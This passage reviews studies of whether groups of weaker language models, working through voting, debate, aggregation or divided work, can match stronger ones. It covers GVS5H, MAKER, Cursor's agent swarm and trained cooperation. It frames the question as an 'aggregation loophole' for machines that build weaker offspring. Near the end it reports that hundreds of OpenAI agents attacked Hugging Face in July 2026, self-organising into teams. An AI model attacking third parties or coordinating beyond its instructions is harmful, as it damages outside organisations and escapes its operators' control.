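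Peng and colleagues tested this explanation by correcting each weaker model individually, using the training questions. In 7 of the 16 groups, the best corrected model alone matched or beat the strongest model. But it matched the best pair in only two groups, so combining two models does seem to add something. They did not correct the strongest model in the same way, which would have made the fairest comparison.

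The simple average gives cleaner evidence because it can't lower both forecasts. It succeeded 6 per cent of the time, so pooling by itself can beat a stronger model but usually doesn't. Among fairly recent models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, combined with weights that add up to almost exactly one, beat Grok 4.1 Fast, the strongest forecaster in their group, although this was the best of 91 pairs.

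More elaborate methods than simple averaging may do better. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that a simple average often has only a modest advantage over a randomly chosen forecaster, and that people may remember the striking successes. According to Peng and colleagues, trained methods for combining forecasts outperformed every individual model in Douven's experiments with 15 models. But that crowd included the best model, which made the test easier than pooling only weaker models.

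### Four models against the best one

In *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) tested pooling without learned weights. They asked five models to predict which sentences readers would highlight in web articles. The readers used a highlighting service for their own purposes and mostly could not see one another's marks. The test used 112 articles, excluding very short ones and those with few readers.

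Each model ranked all the sentences in an article. To combine the rankings, Nakayashiki and Watanabe gave each sentence points according to its place in each ranking and added them up. They usually included another ranking that favours earlier sentences, because readers highlight more near the start. They scored rankings by average precision, which is higher when the sentences that readers highlighted are near the top.

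| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Half of the readers predicting the other half | 0.444 |
| All five models plus position | 0.363 |
| Four models without the best one, plus position | 0.357 |
| Three models without either Gemini model, plus position | 0.349 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.348 |
| Best single model plus position | 0.336 |
| Earlier sentences first | 0.241 |

The four weaker models beat the best one by 0.021 when both sides used position (95 per cent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.035), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nakayashiki and Watanabe then published their hypotheses and methods of analysis before repeating the test on 217 other articles, and the four models won again. This makes the result more trustworthy than if they had chosen a winner afterwards.

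But this comparison favors the four models, because adding position lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Their lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro without position is only about 0.010, less than half as large, and the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

The four models included Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is related to the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and was the second-best of the five by itself. Without Flash, the other three models' lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro with position fell to 0.013. The interval only just excludes zero, and the lead did not hold up in a version with fewer random splits of the readers. Their lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself was about 0.002. Nakayashiki and Watanabe conclude that the three models at least equalled the best one and may have beaten it slightly.

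They also trained a single model with 8 billion parameters to imitate the combined ranking of all five. It kept 90 per cent of the group's lead over simply putting earlier sentences first, and its score did not differ significantly from that of the best single model.

The group's advantage came from small differences between models that mostly agreed. Earlier work by the same researchers found that models agree with one another several times more than human readers do. Nakayashiki and Watanabe expect the advantage to shrink as models become more alike. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because the most accurate models were also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

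## Does it help weaker models to read and revise each other's answers?

Voting and averaging take the answers as they stand, so a model that makes a slip has no chance to correct it. Multi-agent debate lets the models read one another's work first. The best-known version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

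1. Several models answer a question independently.
2. Each model receives the others' answers and reasoning, and writes a new answer.
3. The models repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
4. If they still disagree, a majority vote decides.

In one example, models had to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One model guessed and answered 225, while another correctly worked out 595. After reading the correct solution, the first model fixed its number of rubies but still miscounted the emeralds, and answered 560. After another round, it answered 595.

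Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds.

| Task | One model | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |

Discussion produced nearly all of the gain on arithmetic. On school mathematics, voting alone produced half of the gain, and the other four points are close to the stated uncertainty of 3.5 to 3.9 points on each score. In some debates the group reached the right answer even though every model started with a wrong one, which a vote on the starting answers could not have done.

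A decisive test must meet five conditions. None of the experiments in this section meets the condition that a builder made the group's members. All of them meet the condition on equal tasks, with one possible exception noted below. Du and colleagues' main experiments meet two of the other three conditions, because they had no outside help and specified the numbers of models and rounds. They fail the condition that the members be weaker, because the group consisted of copies of the model it was compared with.

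### How much of the gain comes from voting?

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a simple vote on seven benchmarks. It used five copies of a small model, two to five rounds of debate, and three arrangements for which copies read each other's answers.

| Average score | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
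| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate with both models, although the debates took more computation. With Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99 per cent and the best debate format 76 per cent. On the other six benchmarks, the averages were almost equal, at 73.2 per cent for voting and 73.4 for debate. With Llama, voting was still 2.3 points ahead on those six.

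Choi and colleagues also found a possible reason why earlier work favoured debate. A program has to pick the final answer out of each model's text, and it can miss a right answer that appears in an unexpected form. Debate beat voting by 75.3 to 67.0 per cent when they scored Qwen on GSM8K with Du and colleagues' extraction method. But voting beat debate by 94.0 to 88.7 per cent when they told the models to mark their final answers in a fixed format. This makes the original gains much less convincing, though it doesn't prove them false, since the models were different.

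This experiment meets the same conditions as Du and colleagues' experiment and also fails on scores. It tests whether discussion adds anything to a vote, which is a narrower question than whether weaker models can beat a stronger one.

### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model similar to Pólya's urn, a standard problem in probability. Each member of the group has an urn of balls, with one colour for each possible answer, and draws a ball to choose its answer. Then it looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

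Suppose five members each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right, and each urn will then hold six right balls out of ten, which is still 60 per cent. If four answers happen to be right, the share rises to 70 per cent, and if only two are, it falls to 50 per cent. These changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call this a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value.

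The vote can still get worse. In this example, a majority of the five answers is right 68.3 per cent of the time before any exchange, but only 66.7 per cent after one. Each member is as accurate as before, but all five have now seen the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The proof assumes that members respond only to how many others gave each answer, so a good argument has no more influence than a bad one. It also assumes that the peers each member reads are, on average, as likely to be right as that member. The second assumption holds for identical copies that all read one another, but it can fail if each reads only some of the others. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The two theorems can both be correct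 because they make different assumptions about how a member uses its peers' answers.

The measurements only partly fit the urn model. From round 1 to round 5, the Qwen models' average accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent on medical questions, rose by a point on common-sense questions, and fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic. The first exchange may have done more harm than any later one. A single Qwen model solved 81.4 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but the debaters averaged only 54.0 per cent in round 1. If round 1 is the first exchange, as the paper's numbering suggests, discussion lowered accuracy there rather than leaving it unchanged.

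Choi and colleagues then changed the rules so that a member kept any answer that matched the majority. This raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below the plain vote. Making members keep every right answer helped much more, raising the score on formal logic from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent after five rounds, but this requires someone to know which answers are right.

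### When discussion does add something

Some newer models seem to respond to the quality of an argument. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*When Debate Helps*, 2026) ran the same kind of debate with two small Qwen models. Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote, while the later Qwen3-4B gained consistently.

In their main comparison, Zhao and colleagues tested debate among four copies of a model against a majority vote of 20 independent answers, which they treat as an equal budget. Debate scored higher on average, by 74.8 to 71.6 per cent with Qwen3-4B and by 60.1 to 58.2 per cent with OLMo-3-7B. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50 per cent and voting scored 30. Without those questions, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. With OLMo, voting did better on both mathematics benchmarks.

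They also separated the effect of discussion from the effect of how the group picks its final answer. A vote followed by a judge scored 76.5 per cent when applied to the members' first answers and 78.5 per cent when applied to their answers after three rounds of discussion. Discussion therefore added about two points, although it also used more computation.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models respond to reasoning or only to how many times each answer appears. They took questions whose first answers were a mix of right and wrong, removed the stated answers from a correct and an incorrect explanation of equal length, and showed each to a model. The correct explanation moved the model further towards the right answer than the incorrect one did in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Under the urn model, an explanation with no stated answer would have no effect, so the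 assumption that only the counts matter looks wrong for these models.

More varied members also helped. Zhao and colleagues made small random changes to a model's parameters and selected four variants that tended to be right on different questions. Over five runs, these groups beat ordinary debate by an average of one to two points. Zhao and colleagues still warn that debate is not generally better than voting. They reported the budgets for their main comparison, which used no outside help, but the members were again copies of the model they were competing with.

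The paper also gives an exact formula for when discussion pays off. The gain over a vote equals

(outvoted × recovered) + (missing × discovered) − (vote right × spoiled).

"Outvoted" is the share of questions where at least one member has the right answer but loses the vote, and "recovered" is the fraction of these that discussion corrects. "Missing" is the share where no member starts with the right answer, and "discovered" is the fraction of these that the group later solves. "Spoiled" is the fraction of correct votes that discussion overturns.

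Suppose a group's vote is right on 70 per cent of questions, the right answer is outvoted on 10 per cent, and no model gives it on the other 20 per cent. If discussion recovers half of the outvoted answers, finds 5 per cent of the missing ones and spoils 5 per cent of the correct votes, accuracy rises by 5 + 1 − 3.5 = 2.5 percentage points. If it spoils 10 per cent of the correct votes, accuracy falls by 1 point. A group that is usually right has many correct answers to lose, so discussion can cancel its benefit even if it only occasionally persuades models to abandon them.

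### When a wrong answer persuades

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) measured this kind of damage on the task of classifying how the parts of an argument relate. One model made a first prediction, debaters argued about it, and a judge gave the final answer. When every case went to debate, 249 predictions improved and 236 got worse.

The effect depended on how confident the first model was. When its confidence was high, debate changed 49 predictions, and 62 per cent of those changes were for the worse. The first prediction was usually right, but a debater could mislead the judge with a plausible argument against it. When confidence was low, debate helped considerably. The system therefore did better when it debated only the 14 per cent of cases where the first model was least certain. This experiment compared the system with its own first predictions and not with a stronger model,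 so it doesn't meet the condition on scores.

Models that revise their own answers have the same weakness. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), models often abandoned right answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree with flawed arguments instead of challenging them. Accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. This is a bad sign for a group of offspring, which has no member as strong as the builder to resist a bad argument. The experiments measured changes within mixed groups, so they too did not compare a group with a stronger machine outside it.

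More stubborn models might avoid some of the damage. Du and colleagues found that prompting models to hold to their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Some recent models rarely change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 opinion questions. Their final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons. Friendly or hostile instructions strongly affected how much agreement the models expressed but had little effect on their choices. Opinion questions have no right answers, so Qian's experiment can't test whether a group exceeds its builder. If models are equally stubborn on factual questions, discussion would spoil fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones.

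### Writing a new answer from several old ones

A model can also use other answers to write a better one. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged models in layers. Models in the first layer answer the question, and each model in a later layer reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes its own.

Using only openly available models, this system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o. In this benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each of a system's responses with one from GPT-4, and the score is the adjusted share of comparisons that the system wins. The score therefore measures what the judge prefers, which may differ from what is correct.

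This comes closer to testing the loophole than the debates between copies. GPT-4o was apparently the runner-up on the leaderboard, so each open model presumably scored below it, and no stronger model helped write the answers. But the group produced several layers of answers and GPT-4o only one, so they used very different amounts of compute.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), a reply, found that combining several answers from one strong model often works better than mixing models. Mixing adds variety, but it also brings in worse answers, which can lower the quality of the final one. The reply's record score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fails the condition on scores because it came from using top-performing models throughout. But a builder could still make many copies of the best offspring allowed, and the reply's results suggest that this may be better than making a varied group of weaker ones.

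Recursive self-aggregation takes the single-model approach further. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. The model writes 16 independent solutions to a problem.
2. The program draws 16 random sets of four solutions from these.
3. For each set, the model reads the four solutions and writes an improved one, which gives 16 new solutions.
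4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, up to about ten rounds in total, then picks one of the final solutions at random.

In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 362,880 that end in 1. All four solutions in a set excluded multiples of 5, but only one also excluded even numbers, which can't end in 1 either. The new solution excluded both, which left ten divisors to check.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and compared the method with a majority vote among 160 independent answers. Both approaches generated about the same number of answers, but the rewriting model also read four earlier solutions each time.

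| Benchmark | One answer | Vote among 160 | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (mathematics) | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| Reasoning Gym (games) | 53.9% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | – | 56.7% |
| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

LiveCodeBench has no voting score because two correct programs are rarely identical. The largest gain over voting came on HMMT-25, while voting did slightly better on SuperGPQA, whose questions are multiple-choice. Most of the benefit of combining solutions appeared when the model went from revising one solution to reading two at a time.

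With this method, Qwen3-4B matched and sometimes beat DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), two much stronger reasoning models from early 2025. Because it was weaker and had no outside checker, the result meets the conditions on scores and help. Venkatraman and colleagues report that it generated about 160 answers per problem, each up to 8,192 tokens long, for a total of up to 1.3 million tokens. The larger models answered without the method, so the budgets were unequal.

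A second experiment suggests that the group need not cost more than the stronger model. On ARC-AGI-2, the method raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8 to 59.3 per cent, higher than Gemini 3 Deep Think's, at about a tenth of the cost. Flash alone was weaker than Deep Think and had no help from a stronger model, so this result also meets the conditions on scores, help and stated resources. But Flash's score is for the public puzzles, and official scores usually come from hidden ones, so the two models may not have been tested on the same puzzles.

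The method's accuracy is limited by the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 current solutions is right. Over successive rounds, the accuracy of a randomly chosen solution rises towards that share, which stayed roughly constant on the mathematics problems. Rewriting therefore seems mainly to spread right answers that were already among the first attempts. It achieves much of what a checker would, without needing a stronger model or a set of tests.

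Training can make a model better or worse at using other models' answers. Venkatraman and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B only to solve problems, and it did worse than the original at combining solutions in four of five tests. A version also trained to combine solutions beat the original in four of five. A builder could likewise train the machines it makes to use one another's work, which most groups of ready-made models have not been trained to do.

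## Can weaker machines win by dividing the work?

When models vote or debate, each of them attempts the whole problem. An organiser can instead give each model a different part, then check and join the results. The group could then finish a job too big for any one member, provided each member can do its part and someone finds a workable way to split the job.

Splitting a long task can also help language models by shortening the text each one works from. A model's context is the text it can take into account at one time, including its instructions and whatever it has written so far. Models tend to make more mistakes as the context grows. A group member that does one small part can start with a new context containing only the information needed for that part.

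### A task with 1,048,575 steps

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575.

Each move is easy, but one wrong move ruins the solution. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of getting through the first 69 moves without a mistake, and about one chance in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ of reaching the end. A model that averages one mistake in a million moves would still reach the end only 35 per cent of the time.

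Voting on every move changes this. Suppose that copies of a model answer independently, and that each gives either the right answer, with probability p, or one particular wrong answer. Voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. To find the chance of a wrong decision, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and flip every vote in it. The flipped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones than the original, so its probability is the original's multiplied by

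((1 − p) / p)ᵏ.

This holds for every such sequence, so the same number gives the odds of a wrong decision against a right one. The chance of getting all s moves right is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)ˢ.

For the 20-disk puzzle, with p at 99 per cent, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Chance of finishing | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
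| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically none | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically none | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

A lead of four takes only a third more votes than a lead of three, but it makes success almost certain.

The members can be much worse than this. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and an answer needs a lead of eight votes to win, the group finishes the puzzle 97.6 per cent of the time. Machines that make a mistake every ten moves can therefore beat a lone builder that makes one every million moves. However, the group uses more resources, since it needs about ten answers per move and the builder needs only one.

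The vote has to come after each small step. A machine that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time would make 1,000 moves in a row without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries, so voters who each attempted long stretches would hardly ever agree on a right answer. More votes help only if the right answer is the most likely one at every move.

### A million moves in practice

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this method with a system called MAKER in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but almost never with many more. MAKER used a separate set of model calls for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions.

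The researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves and estimated what each model would cost. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few mistakes per move as more advanced ones, so the researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. They required an answer to lead by three votes. MAKER also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

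The theory fits this result quite well. The model's ordinary answers were wrong roughly once in 1,000 moves. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing with a lead of three, and a 35 per cent chance with a lead of two.

However, the votes were not perfectly independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times, but the full puzzle contained a few moves that were unusually hard for no obvious reason, including one that took 18 rounds. When long and badly formatted answers were kept, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Discarding those answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced these shared errors.

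MAKER is less impressive as a test of the aggregation loophole because people organised the work. Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step and put the strategy in every prompt, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. They report that models asked to find their own strategy most often suggest the one the researchers supplied, so the help may have been small for this puzzle. On a less familiar task, the hardest part could be finding the right way to split the work.

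A builder could also solve the puzzle by writing a short program, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. Stronger models failed only when they had to write out every move themselves. The experiment shows that a group of small models can carry out a long procedure far more reliably than a single model working through it in one go, but not that the group can do something a stronger machine couldn't do by any method.

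An early extension was meant to remove the human organiser. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the parts are small enough to solve. Meyerson and colleagues call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, but they still had to design the roles and the voting rules.

### Some tasks don't split

Each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the last, but MAKER could pass everything the next call needed in a short description of the disks. Other sequential tasks are harder to hand over. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared lone agents with teams on six benchmarks that require many steps. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

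There were four kinds of team. In "independent" teams, members worked separately and a program joined their outputs without choosing among them. "Centralised" teams had an organiser that assigned and checked the work. In "decentralised" teams, members talked directly to one another, and "hybrid" teams had both an organiser and some direct conversation. Every agent in a comparison had the same tools and instructions. A lone agent got more rounds of work than each member of a team, to keep the computation similar.

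The scores below are averages across models, and the changes are relative to the lone agent's score.

| Benchmark | Lone agent | Best kind of team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
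| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was almost zero (−0.3 per cent). Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified used only 20 problems per combination, so the small differences on them may be due to chance. The differences on company analysis and Minecraft are much too large to be due to chance.

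The records of what the agents did help explain both results. To assess a merger, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and an organiser then combined their findings. A lone agent had to do these tasks one after another and covered each in less depth. In Minecraft, by contrast, a lone agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful. The team used much of its limited budget on messages about unnecessary work.

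Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop helping once a lone agent scored above about 45 per cent. This is only a rough guide, since a lone agent scored above that on WorkBench and decentralised teams still made a small gain. But it suggests that weak models have more to gain from teamwork than strong ones, as the aggregation loophole would require.

These teams consisted of copies of the model they were competing with, so their members were not weaker than it. The averages for company analysis do allow a rough comparison between teams of weaker models and stronger models working alone. Google's models scored 28.0 per cent alone and 74.0 per cent in centralised teams, while OpenAI's scored 46.5 per cent alone, so the weaker models apparently did much better in teams than the stronger ones did alone. But these averages may cover only some of the models, because the three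 developers' centralised teams average about 72 per cent, while the paper gives 63.1 per cent for centralised teams overall.

### Strong planners with cheaper workers

A builder might do the difficult part, working out how to split the task, and leave the rest to weaker machines. In July 2026, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, published a test of this arrangement. In Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, groups of agents had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet.

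Planner agents divided the project into parts, and divided those parts again where necessary, but never wrote code. Each worker agent only wrote the code for one small part. Cursor then tested the finished program on millions of database queries with known answers. It had not told the agents about these tests.

Four combinations of models used the latest version of the system. After four hours they passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, and all of them eventually passed every test. Their costs were very different:

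| Planner | Worker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

In the cheapest combination, the workers produced most of the text for $411. The planner wrote much less but accounted for about two thirds of the total cost. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, from The Decoder, also reports that a run by a single model cost $5,153 with Opus 4.8 and $20,057 with Fable 5.

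This is good evidence that cheaper models can do most of the work on a large project, but it doesn't show weaker models beating a stronger one. The planner was a frontier model, so the group included a model at least as strong as the one it might be compared with. Cursor graded the single-model runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality. Every group reached 100 per cent on the final tests, so those scores couldn't show that one did better than another. The workers may not have been very weak either, since The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

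The test better shows how much the organisation matters. Cursor ran an older version of its system on the same task with the same models. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old system recorded 68,000 sets of code changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's rate. Most of this work seems to have been wasted. Agents kept editing the same files in incompatible ways, which caused more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused the run, compared with fewer than 1,000 in four hours under the new system. Planners unaware of one another's work had also produced three separate packages for handling database queries.

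Several changes account for the difference, although Cursor did not measure their effects separately. Planners now settle design questions before delegating work, and record their decisions in shared documents. When two workers' changes conflict, a third agent resolves them, because the workers had tended to overwrite each other's changes or give up on their own. Other agents review the code, and some see the worker's full record while others see only the result. Cursor is describing its own product, so the comparison deserves independent testing. But the same models worked well under one organiser and interfered with each other's work under another, so the members' abilities alone don't determine what a group can do.

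### One gorilla against five humans

Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, without a strong planner, in *GVS5H*. They had a model organise fresh copies of itself and compared the result with a single call to the stronger Claude Fable 5. The title stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", but the number of copies isn't fixed at five. For the model with the largest gain, the system averaged about 6.5 calls per problem. Most of the researchers work at Persis Capital, an investment firm.

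The copies communicate only through shared files, which hold the plan, the notes and the current program. The procedure is:

1. A manager writes a short plan and a list of tasks.
2. A worker lists possible approaches and likely difficulties, without writing a solution.
3. The manager updates the list and chooses one task.
4. A new worker does that task, then rewrites the program and the notes.
5. Where possible, ordinary software runs the program on the problem's public example tests and tells the manager the result.
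6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5, up to ten times. If the manager hasn't approved a solution by then, a final worker writes one.

Gao and colleagues used the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming tasks. They ran every model five times. The costs are for one run through all 100 problems.

| Model | Single call | With manager | Cost of single calls | Cost with manager |
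|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | – | $61.11 | – |

Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, gained 25.6 percentage points and finished two points ahead of Fable 5. This meets four of the five conditions for a decisive test: the members were much weaker than the model they competed with, no stronger machine helped them, the paper states what both sides used, and both sides worked on the same problems. As usual, the missing condition is that the stronger machine should have built the weaker ones.

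The result is better described as a tie than a win. After correcting for the testing of five models, the p-value for the two-point lead is 0.88, so chance could easily explain it. The Qwen group is unlikely to be much worse than Fable 5, since the lower limit on its lead is about −0.8 points. The Qwen model had started 23.6 points behind, so a tie is still a large change.

Some of that change comes from the 128,000-token limit on how much a model could write in one call. Working alone, Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit in 150 of its 500 attempts, and 35 attempts ended without any program. In one longer run it wrote the same phrase about letters of the alphabet 7,743 times. The manager avoids reaching the limit by ending each call sooner and saving the work to a file. But the limit can't explain most of the improvement, because the lone model still scored only 70.0 per cent when the researchers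 raised the limit to 250,000 tokens.

Fable 5 produced no program in nine of its 500 attempts, six times because it refused on safety grounds. Excluding those nine attempts would raise its score to 92.1 per cent, almost level with the Qwen group's 92.4.

The group could also test its programs, which Fable 5 could not do in a single call. The system could run public example tests for 73 of the 100 problems, and if a program failed, the manager had to keep working. These tests are less complete than the hidden ones that decide the score.

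The ranking also depends on corrections to the benchmark. Gao and colleagues found that its grading software mishandled one common way of reading input, so it failed some correct programs. It also accepted only one answer to each of four problems that have several right answers. Before the corrections, Fable 5 led the Qwen group by 87.4 to 84.4 per cent. Fixing both faults put the Qwen group ahead, raising its score by 8.0 points and Fable 5's by only 3.0, because Fable 5 never used the affected input method. The corrections seem justified, and the researchers published their code and the models' outputs so that others can check them.

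*¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026) describes an outside attempt to reproduce the result, but the attempt adds little evidence because it covered only the first ten problems, with five attempts at each. The new version solved an average of 9.8 problems and the original system 9.6, while Fable 5 solved 8.0. Ten problems are too few to tell which of the two systems is better. Fable 5 also did worse on these ten than on the full set, so they may happen to suit the groups.

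A group of GPT-5.6 Luna copies scored about the same as a single call to the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, 81.2 per cent compared with 80.8, for less than half the price. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 93.0 per cent at about 9 per cent of Fable 5's cost. Low prices per token are an important reason for these savings, since the Qwen3.8-27B group wrote about 15 times as much text as Fable 5 but still cost less.

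Organising the work didn't help every model. In a separate set of tests with an earlier version of the system, Kimi K3 scored 86 per cent both with and without the manager when it could reason before answering. Qwen3.6-35B did worse with the manager when it couldn't reason first. On one problem, it had found an efficient method in a single call without the manager. With the manager, it listed the same method but ruled it out as too likely to cause errors, and chose a slower one. A worker then introduced a bug. Every later worker read the same notes, so a bad early decision was hard to undo. Gao and colleagues suggest giving some workers only the original problem, so that there are a few independent attempts to compare with the rest.

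Transcripts of successful runs suggest why dividing the work still often helps. The manager's plan put the key mathematical idea into a file before coding began, so later workers could build on it instead of working it out again. When a problem had several connected goals, workers could handle them separately. Models that couldn't plan well on their own or couldn't stop reasoning once they had an answer gained the most.

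### Teaching copies to cooperate

GVS5H gives an untrained group a fixed routine. A builder could also train its offspring to organise themselves. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of four identical small models. The models had no leader, assigned roles or set turn order. Each could message the others and read their messages at any time.

In the first task, each of four models received a secret number, and the group had to produce all four numbers in order. This becomes difficult as groups grow, because at least one model has to receive every number. If each message gets through and is correctly recorded 95 per cent of the time, a given model in a group of four collects the other three numbers about 86 per cent of the time. In a group of 16, it would collect the other 15 about 46 per cent of the time.

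When the whole group earned a reward if any member gave the right list, groups learned to send each number to everyone once and succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Success was 13 per cent when each model earned a reward only for its own answer. A model then gained nothing from revealing its number, so many stopped sharing and waited for the others to go first. A builder that trained each of the machines it built to do well individually might therefore end up with a group that can't pool what it knows.

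In the second task, the models searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Groups learned to claim different branches and report the ones they had finished, whereas models without messages tended to try the same doors first. Four cooperating models did nearly as well as the best of six that had trained and worked alone, and six cooperating models beat the best of six by about seven percentage points. Sharing the reward made no clear difference in the maze, because teammates' reports already helped each model earn its own reward.

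Jha and colleagues matched the training and token allowance, so the gain in the maze came from cooperation, not extra attempts. They used two simple tasks and one training run for each condition. The 16-member groups struggled to collect all the numbers. Because the groups competed against models of the same size, the study shows that weak models can learn to divide work without an organiser, but not that they can overtake a stronger model that way.

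OpenAI has trained much stronger models in a similar way. Understanding AI reports that some of OpenAI's training now places models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and messages from other agents tended to disrupt them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together for a few days to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

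It isn't clear how much the number of agents contributed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on cooperation between agents, said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but the company hadn't tested this because of the cost. He gave most of the credit to the model: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

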